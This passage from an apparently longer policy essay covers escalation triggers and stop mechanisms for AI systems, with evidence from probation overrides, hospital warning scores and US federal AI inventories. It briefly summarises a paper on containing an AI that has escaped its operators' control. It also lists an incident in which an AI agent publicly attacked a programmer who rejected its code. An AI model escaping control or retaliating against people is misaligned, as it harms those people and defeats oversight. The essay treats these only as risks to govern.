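The office also needs a manual fallback, and staff who still know how to use it. For suspensions the fallback is simple, because payments can continue while caseworkers check as many cases as they have time for. The office saves less money, but claimants can still buy food.

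Based on these tests, the office could send a system to the board unless a drill in the past year has shown that staff can stop it, and undo what it has done, before a foreseeable fault causes significant lasting harm. For example, the trigger wouldn't apply if a wrongly suspended claimant would miss the rent after five days and the drill showed that staff could restore payments in two. Wording the trigger as "the system has irreversible effects" would be too broad, because it would cover every system that sends an email.

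A project team can avoid this trigger by building and testing a way to stop the system, which is what the office wants. This makes the trigger easier to defend than one a team can avoid by adding a reviewer who does very little.

### Systems that are dangerous to stop

Some systems do more harm when they stop than when they run badly. A driverless car that halts in the fast lane may cause a crash. If the benefits office's software also made the regular payments, switching it off on a Friday to protect a few hundred people could leave 40,000 without money. For this reason, Article 14 calls for a safe state, and NIST says that development and deployment should cease "in a safe manner". For the payment software, a safe state might be to repeat last month's payments until someone finds the fault.

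*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) considers the extreme case in which an AI system has escaped its operators' control and governments can contain it only by restricting critical infrastructure such as power or networks. Those restrictions would also cause severe damage, so any recovery plan has to cover harm from both the containment and the AI. The paper suggests setting a damage threshold above which such measures become justified.

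A threshold based on damage already done could lead staff to act too late, or to act when the danger has nearly passed. They should instead compare the damage from stopping the system with the damage still to come. If a fault does 2 units of damage an hour and a shutdown would do 20, staff should shut the system down if they expect the fault to continue for more than another ten hours, however much damage it has done so far. Senior managers should agree on these figures in advance, because a duty officer can't work them out calmly during a night-time incident.

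If a system would be dangerous to stop, that is a reason to escalate it before launch. The board may ask the team to build in steps between full operation and a complete stop. For example, a power company could let its operators take one district at a time off automatic control, and practise with a district that has no hospital.

### Safety devices too fast for human approval

An automatic brake would be useless if it had to wait for a manager's approval. In M-25-21, Vought gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm, and accepts that requiring a person to approve its activation would be impractical. The agency must still decide who oversees the mechanism and who is accountable for it.

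Stock exchanges have used automatic halts for years. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, automated trading briefly erased nearly a trillion dollars of market value within fifteen minutes. Gomez and colleagues describe how regulators responded with market-wide circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. People set the limits in advance and decide what happens after a halt, but nobody has to approve the halt itself.

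An escalation trigger can treat these devices in the same way. The board approves the rule once, after seeing how often the device acts without cause and how often it fails to act when it should. Staff then log every activation, and the case returns to the board if either error becomes more common. The benefits office could use such a device to halt all suspensions whenever an hour's total reaches twice the usual number. A false alarm would delay some savings until a person had looked at the figures. A similar limit could have stopped Knight's trading system within the first minutes.

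Other automatic actions need more caution. A device that stops a cyberattack by disconnecting a hospital's network may also disconnect the patient monitors, so the board has to compare the harm of acting wrongly with the harm of acting late.

### Published model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. A developer that publishes the weights can later delete the download page, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded, stop them running, override their outputs or make anyone install a corrected version. This loss of control is permanent, so even the strict rule that sets D to 1 seems right, at least for the copies.

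Gomez and colleagues would immediately escalate the theft of a model's weights if the model could add significantly to the risk of misuse and nobody had confirmed that the theft was contained. Copies are just as permanent when the developer releases the weights on purpose, but there is time to decide beforehand, so a deliberate release is an obvious case for senior review.

The argument for waiting applies strongly to publishing a model's weights, because a developer can first offer the model through its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw access, and decide some months later whether to publish. Barrett and colleagues list staged release and structured access among their recommended controls. The trial period will not reveal everything, because people can modify a published model in ways that the developer's servers would not allow.

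Publishing the weights also has benefits that a hosted service can't fully match. Outside researchers can examine the model, and the benefits office could run it without sending claimants' records to a supplier. The office could also roll back more easily, because it can keep the version it tested, while a supplier may change or withdraw a hosted model without asking.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues for judging a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing technology already poses. If an equally capable model has been public for a year, releasing another adds little risk. But a developer could use this argument to justify each small step beyond the last release, even if the steps together added a lot of risk. The board should therefore also compare a new model with what was public two or three years earlier.

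A trigger for irreversible releases will apply to every set of published weights, including minor variants. But as with chatbots that reach children, the board doesn't need to review every update. One full review for each model with substantially new abilities is probably enough. The review has to happen before publication, because afterwards the board can change only the next release.

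## What happened when triggers and overrides were used

Hardly anyone has published results from escalation triggers for AI. The available figures are mostly counts of how officials label systems, not of how many people the systems harm. Probation offices and hospitals have used similar rules for longer, and researchers there can compare each decision with what happened afterwards.

### Overrides in US federal probation

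Federal probation officers score each person they supervise on 15 items, such as criminal history, employment and drug use. The total, from 0 to 18, puts the person at one of four levels: low, low/moderate, moderate or high. People at higher levels get closer supervision. An officer who disagrees with the level can override it if a supervisor approves.

In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) followed 259,571 people whom officers scored between 2012 and 2017. Officers overrode the risk level for 10.6% of them, and nearly always raised it. About half of the overrides were policy overrides, which resemble escalation triggers because an officer may use one for anyone in a listed group, whatever the score. The groups are people convicted of sex offences, people who are persistently violent or severely mentally ill, and young people with long criminal records. The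 rest were discretionary overrides, which rely on the officer's own judgement and require a written reason.

Cohen and colleagues then checked whom the police arrested over the next two years. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen person who was arrested had a higher level than a randomly chosen person who was not. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

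| Kind of override | People | Arrested within two years | Accuracy of original level | Accuracy after override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, sex offence | 12,321 | 13.6% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Policy, other groups | 1,931 | 23.8% | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 15.0% | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 15.0% | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The table covers only people with overrides. About nine in ten people overall kept their original level, so the loss of accuracy across the whole system must be smaller than the table shows.

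Most of the loss comes from the sex-offence policy. Officers put 93% of the people it covers at the high level, so the level does little to distinguish between them. Across all kinds of override, officers moved about 6,000 people from the low level to the high one. Yet police arrested 7% of the low scorers with overrides, compared with 18.9% of everyone in the study.

Discretionary overrides did less damage, partly because officers usually raised the level by only one step. But more than half of their reasons, such as drug use or a criminal record, were already part of the score, so officers counted the same facts twice. Some reasons had nothing to do with danger. For example, an officer might raise the level because electronic monitoring takes more work.

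Closer supervision might have prevented arrests, which would make good overrides look like mistakes. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall arrest rate is 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted levels. That argument fails because both figures count the same people, so they have to match. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016), an earlier study, provides better evidence that people with overrides reoffended about as often as others with the same original level. Officers could still have identified extra risk that supervision then offset, but only if the two effects were almost exactly equal.

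The earlier study also shows how much work overrides create. They doubled the share of people at the high level, from 5.7% to 11.4%.

Neither result shows whether the sex-offence policy prevented rare, serious crimes, because the main measure counts an arrest for a minor offence the same as an arrest for rape. The federal courts have since changed the policy, and officers must now finish a background investigation before they assign these people a level.

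Cohen and colleagues would keep overrides but use them sparingly. Officers who can't override a score may change their answers on the form to get the level they want, or supervise people more closely than the level requires. The makers of scoring tools suggest overriding no more than 10% of scores, and perhaps only 2% to 3%, but nobody has worked out the best rate.

### Early-warning scores in hospitals

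Many hospitals use an early-warning score to notice when a patient is getting worse. In the National Early Warning Score, a nurse gives each vital sign up to 3 points depending on how abnormal it is, and calls a doctor if the total reaches 5. A patient can have one very abnormal sign and still have a low total, so hospitals commonly add a trigger that has the nurse call the doctor if any single sign scores 3.

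*Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* (Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of the score for frail older people on 511 patients in three Belgian hospitals. Each rule's alerts counted as correct if, within 12 hours, the patient died unexpectedly, was transferred to intensive care, was suddenly moved to palliative care, or received urgent treatment.

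| Rule | Alerts | Correct alerts | Readings before an event that set off an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 5 or more | 459 | 49.7% | 36.2% |
| Total of 5 or more, or any single sign scoring 3 | 773 | 32.3% | 39.7% |

Every ten days on a 24-bed ward, the single-sign trigger would detect about one more event and raise about 14 more alarms, 13 of them false.

The number of alarms a trigger adds for each extra event it catches depends on the score it supplements. By the same calculation, adding the single-sign trigger to the ordinary score produces about 10 alarms for each extra event caught. The ordinary score misses more events, which leaves more for the trigger to catch.

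Baeyens and colleagues calculated the scores after the study ended, and the nurses never saw them. So the results don't show whether staff would have started to ignore the alarms, or whether any patient would have done better. Of the 348 events, 317 were urgent treatments, which a doctor had by definition already ordered. For these patients, an alarm could at most have brought the treatment forward by some hours.

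Baeyens and colleagues recommend a less demanding response to a single abnormal sign, in which the nurse immediately measures all the vital signs again to check whether the problem is real. They also want a nurse who strongly suspects that a patient is deteriorating to act on that suspicion whatever the score.

Single-sign triggers did better in Oslo. Engebretsen, Bogstrand and colleagues (2020), in *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients*, studied 1,586 emergency patients staff had already classed as urgent. The single-sign rule flagged 31% of them, while a score above 6 flagged 41%. On the accuracy scale used in the probation study, the two were practically equal at predicting who would need critical care in the emergency department (0.685 and 0.680). The score was better at predicting death, though neither predicted it well.

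The Oslo hospital's limits are more extreme, which may explain much of the difference. Its breathing-rate trigger requires more than 40 breaths a minute, while the ordinary score gives 3 points at 25 or more. The comparison may also make the Oslo rule look better than it is, because staff used the rule to call in the team that then gave the critical care.

### High-impact labels in US federal agencies

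US federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, so outsiders can see how often officials apply the high-impact label from M-25-21. The Department of Health and Human Services applied it to two of nearly 450 uses in its 2025 inventory, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* Neither was in full operation. The department listed 13 more as presumed high-impact but decided they were not.

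Other agencies reported very different shares. The counts below come from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which tabulates the government's file.

| Agency | High-impact uses | All reported uses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 215 | 367 | 59% |
| Justice | 114 | 314 | 36% |
| Social Security Administration | 9 | 33 | 27% |
| Homeland Security | 55 | 238 | 23% |
| Energy | 29 | 340 | 9% |
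| Health and Human Services | 2 | 447 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 1 | 425 | 0.2% |
| All agencies | 445 | 3,611 | 12% |

An agency may have a low share without avoiding the rules. NASA says its share is low because most of its AI is still in research, which is plausible for a space agency. A high share can include false alarms. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) notes that the Veterans Affairs list includes a voice bot for call centres. Few callers are likely to be seriously harmed by it.

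The health department's case is harder to explain because the department runs health and welfare programmes. It did not answer FedScoop's questions. One of its offices cares for migrant children who arrive without a parent. The office receives hundreds of forms a day that raise concerns about the safety of children it has released. In 2024 the department described an AI tool that would recommend which forms staff should read first. In its 2025 inventory, the department listed a very similar tool but mentioned only extracting data and checking that forms are complete. It concluded that this use was not high-impact.

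Nobody outside the department can tell from the inventory whether the department narrowed the tool or only rewrote the description. The difference matters because a child in danger could wait longer if software ranked the form last.

Agencies across the government listed 110 AI uses as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. Many agencies reasoned that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it is much easier to determine whether AI is part of a decision than whether it is the principal basis for one.

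Most AI uses with a risk label kept a special status after the change of administration. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that carried the earlier risk labels, 175 were relabelled high-impact and 32 lost their special status. Another eight uses gained special status for the first time. More than half of the downgrades relied on the "principal basis" test.

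That test may soon exclude more uses. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised agencies that AI that helps to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, provided that an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*). The office wrote the memo because it thought agencies were being too cautious. A reviewer who did all this would be a safeguard, but under the memo agencies can skip the testing that could show whether reviewers catch the AI's mistakes.

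### Changing the label instead of the system

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to bring their high-impact uses into line with the required safeguards or stop using them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what several of them did:

- The Environmental Protection Agency relabelled a records system as not high-impact.
- The Department of Energy relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses.
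- Veterans Affairs retired four uses or moved them back to an earlier stage, and filled in the safeguard details for the 90 still in operation.

Relabelling can be correct. The two Energy uses, for example, were Microsoft's general-purpose office assistants, which probably never belonged on the list. But a system relabelled just before a deadline deserves closer review than one that never had the label, and the rules do not require it.

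FedScoop found that very few agencies used waivers, which formally permit them to skip a safeguard. By contrast, agencies decided 110 times that a use wasn't high-impact. This is unsurprising, because officials must renew a waiver every year but can explain the other decision in just two published sentences.

The Department of Homeland Security updated its AI inventory only in July. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, the department's border agency downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard details it had published. The immigration enforcement agency moved a licence-plate reader back to pilot status, although it had been operating since September 2025. Small, short pilots are exempt from the safeguards. But the department explained one downgrade in writing, and it raised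 an airport-screening tool to high-impact.

In the autumn the department went further, with a new AI policy that lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the department's own bans on certain uses, such as improper mass surveillance. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that a waiver must be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, but that critics object that waivers have no independent review or expiry date. This makes the bans weaker than an escalation trigger, because one official can permit a prohibited use and no rule requires anyone more senior to review it.

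A use that keeps its high-impact label may still lack the required safeguards. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information. By AI Analytics' count, only 16 of the 445 high-impact uses reported an established way to appeal. Many of the 445 were not yet in operation, and an agency may have acted even if it left an entry blank. Some agencies have since filled in their entries. Still, a claimant harmed in 2025 would have found little in the inventory about how to object.

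### Hiring audits in New York City and reviews at Microsoft

Since July 2023, a New York City law has required employers to publish a yearly bias audit if they use software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring. "Null Compliance" (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18.

The others may not have broken the law. Each employer decides for itself whether its software assists enough for the law to apply, and if it decides the software does not, it has nothing to publish. The researchers could not distinguish an employer with no such software from one that had interpreted the law in its own favor. Outsiders can learn even less from New York's disclosures than from the federal inventories, which list the 110 uses that officials removed from the high-impact category.

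Microsoft's internal scheme is closer to an escalation trigger. Staff must submit a planned system for special review if it could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) records more than 900 submissions since 2019, including 300 in 2023. That is about six a week, which is manageable for a dedicated team but too many for a board that meets once a quarter. The totals don't show how often the reviewers changed or stopped a system.

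### A stress test on ten AI incidents

Escalation rules also apply after something has gone wrong. Gomez and colleagues wrote eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, then stress-tested them on ten incidents, sorting each into one of three groups.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-backed hacking with an AI coding tool; mass production of sexual deepfakes; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian influence campaign; Russian websites whose false claims chatbots repeated |
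| Alert other countries | An exposed database of AI agents' access keys; an agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code |
| Discard | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin; military targeting software; an AI company's alleged failure to report a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The three discarded cases did not meet the criteria. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part in the ricin plot, and existing rules exclude military AI. In the shooting case, the company's systems had allegedly flagged the user's violent conversations, but the AI had not caused the attack. A scheme that screens first for harm caused by AI will miss a case in which staff had a warning and did not pass it on. An organisation could add a separate trigger for credible warnings of violence to catch such cases.

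The result of five out of ten is not a detection rate, because the same team wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results, and there is no independent list of the incidents that deserved escalation.

#### Why gradual harm escapes

Most incident rules assess one event at a time. At the peak of the Grok deepfake incident, people were using the image generator to make about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour. A single image might rate 2 or 3 for severity on a five-point scale, and escalation requires a 4, so an assessor who judged each image separately would escalate none of them.

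Gomez and colleagues therefore group incidents that share a cause and rate the group. The EU already requires banks to do this for technology failures. Grouping only partly worked for the AI cases. Neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached 4 in any one category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both rated 3 in several categories, but the scheme had no rule for combining those ratings. Gomez and colleagues still record both as escalated, so they seem to have relied on judgement where the written scale was insufficient. An assessor who applied the scale more strictly might have discarded both.

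Psychological harm from chatbots has no clear beginning or end, so a rule that waits for an incident may never apply. OpenAI's figures on users in distress describe an ongoing problem. A change in the rate of distress could serve as a trigger, but developers would first have to agree on what to count and then count it continuously. They publish only occasional figures, in categories that don't match.

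Some rules also apply only once harm is proven. Under California's SB 53, as Gomez and colleagues read it, the theft of a model's weights becomes a reportable incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer that detects the theft usually can't see what the thief does next. Public health officials avoid this problem by requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

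The benefits office could miss gradual harm just as easily. Suppose a rounding fault underpays each of its 40,000 claimants by $3 a week. Staff would rate each complaint as trivial, but over a year the claimants would lose 40,000 × $3 × 52 = $6.24 million. The office would catch this only if somebody grouped the complaints by cause and compared the total loss with a limit.

### Which findings apply to AI review

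The probation result is the most discouraging of these findings, but it applies mainly to minimum ratings. Officers replaced a person's risk level with a higher one, and Cohen and colleagues tested how well the new level predicted outcomes. A trigger that only changes who decides can't make the score less accurate, because the score stays the same.

False alarms also affect different people in each setting. In probation, someone who would not have reoffended gets months of closer supervision. On a hospital ward, a doctor loses a few minutes. When an AI project goes to the board unnecessarily, staff lose some hours and the public may wait longer for a useful system.

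A trigger can be useful even if it predicts harm poorly. Suppose only one in 200 of the systems that meet a trigger would ever cause a grave harm. A named person with authority would still have asked how each of the 200 could go wrong and who would stop it. For rare, grave harms, making someone responsible in this way may matter more than ranking the risks more accurately.

This defence could excuse even a useless trigger unless the office measures something other than accuracy. It could record whether each review led to a new condition, a smaller launch, a delay or a refusal. If the board approved all 200 systems as submitted, the trigger would probably have added very little safety.

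### The price of 80 extra reviews

In a hypothetical year, the benefits office and the city's other departments submit 400 AI proposals. The board reviews 40 of them because of their risk scores alone and finds that ten are serious. Triggers add another 80 reviews, of which four find serious cases and 76 are false alarms, so the board does 20 extra reviews for each additional serious case. The share of its reviews that find a serious case falls from 25% to about 12%.

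If each review takes five hours of staff and board time, finding one extra serious case takes 100 hours. That is worth the time if the case is a payment system that would have wrongly suspended 500 people, but it is a lot of time to spend on a form that would have confused them. The office also has to account for the delay to 76 harmless projects, some of which would have helped people.

An average of 20 can hide large differences between triggers:

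| Trigger | Extra reviews | Serious cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated consequential decision | 20 | 3 |
| No tested way to stop the system | 10 | 1 |
| Sensitive data used for a new purpose | 50 | 0 |

Without the last trigger, the number of reviews per serious case would fall to 7.5. But 50 reviews are too few to show that the trigger is useless. Even if nearly 6% of such projects were serious, the office would have a 5% chance of finding none in 50. The office could use the Belgian recheck and have a privacy officer from outside the project team spend 20 minutes on each case, then forward only those that raise a real question.

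The office should also compare its triggers with reviewing proposals at random. The remaining 280 proposals did not reach the board through either their scores or the triggers. If an auditor read a random 28 of them and found one serious case, that would suggest that about ten went unnoticed. Together with four found by the triggers, that would make about 14 serious cases among the 360 proposals with scores too low for the board. Reviewing 80 of those 360 at random would find about three, so the triggers would be hardly better than chance.

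One case in a sample of 28 is weak evidence, and the true number of missed cases could be from one to about 50. The office would need several years of samples to estimate it confidently. Without any sample, it would know only how many serious cases its triggers found, and could easily take that number as proof that the triggers were working.

### Rules for designing triggers

A board can read only so many cases carefully, so the office can start by setting a ceiling, such as 60 triggered reviews a year, and tighten the wording of its triggers if reviews exceed it. The probation system instead used a broad category for sex offences, which sent nearly everyone to the top level.

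Triggers are easier to apply when they test something staff can observe. For example, staff can more easily tell whether an output reaches the person who decides than whether it is a principal basis for the decision. If a trigger depends on a number, the Oslo results suggest setting an extreme threshold. Staff, like the nurse with a strong suspicion, also need a way to escalate a case that worries them but meets no trigger.

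Probation supervisors had to approve every override, and accuracy still fell, so requiring a second person's approval is not enough. The reviewer needs authority to refuse or change the project, and should not depend on the project team for budget or promotion. The office can publish how many cases the reviewer approved, changed and refused.

Federal agencies had a year to comply, but some systems apparently kept running after the deadline without a complete public record of their safeguards. The office should decide in advance what happens if nobody makes a decision in time. A new system would normally wait, and an existing one would stop unless stopping it would be more dangerous than letting it run. The reviewer also needs a deadline, perhaps two weeks.

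When a team concludes that a trigger no longer applies, someone outside the team should sign the reason, and the old entry should stay on file permanently. Downgrading a risk this way should take about as much work as getting a waiver, or staff will choose to downgrade. The file should also record when a team moves a system back to pilot status or rewrites its description, since either change can take the system out of review.

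An auditor who answers to neither the project teams nor the board should read every downgrade and a random sample of the cases that never reached the board. At the health department, this could be as small a task as reading all 13 reclassified uses and a random 50 of the 432 that the department never presumed to be high-impact.
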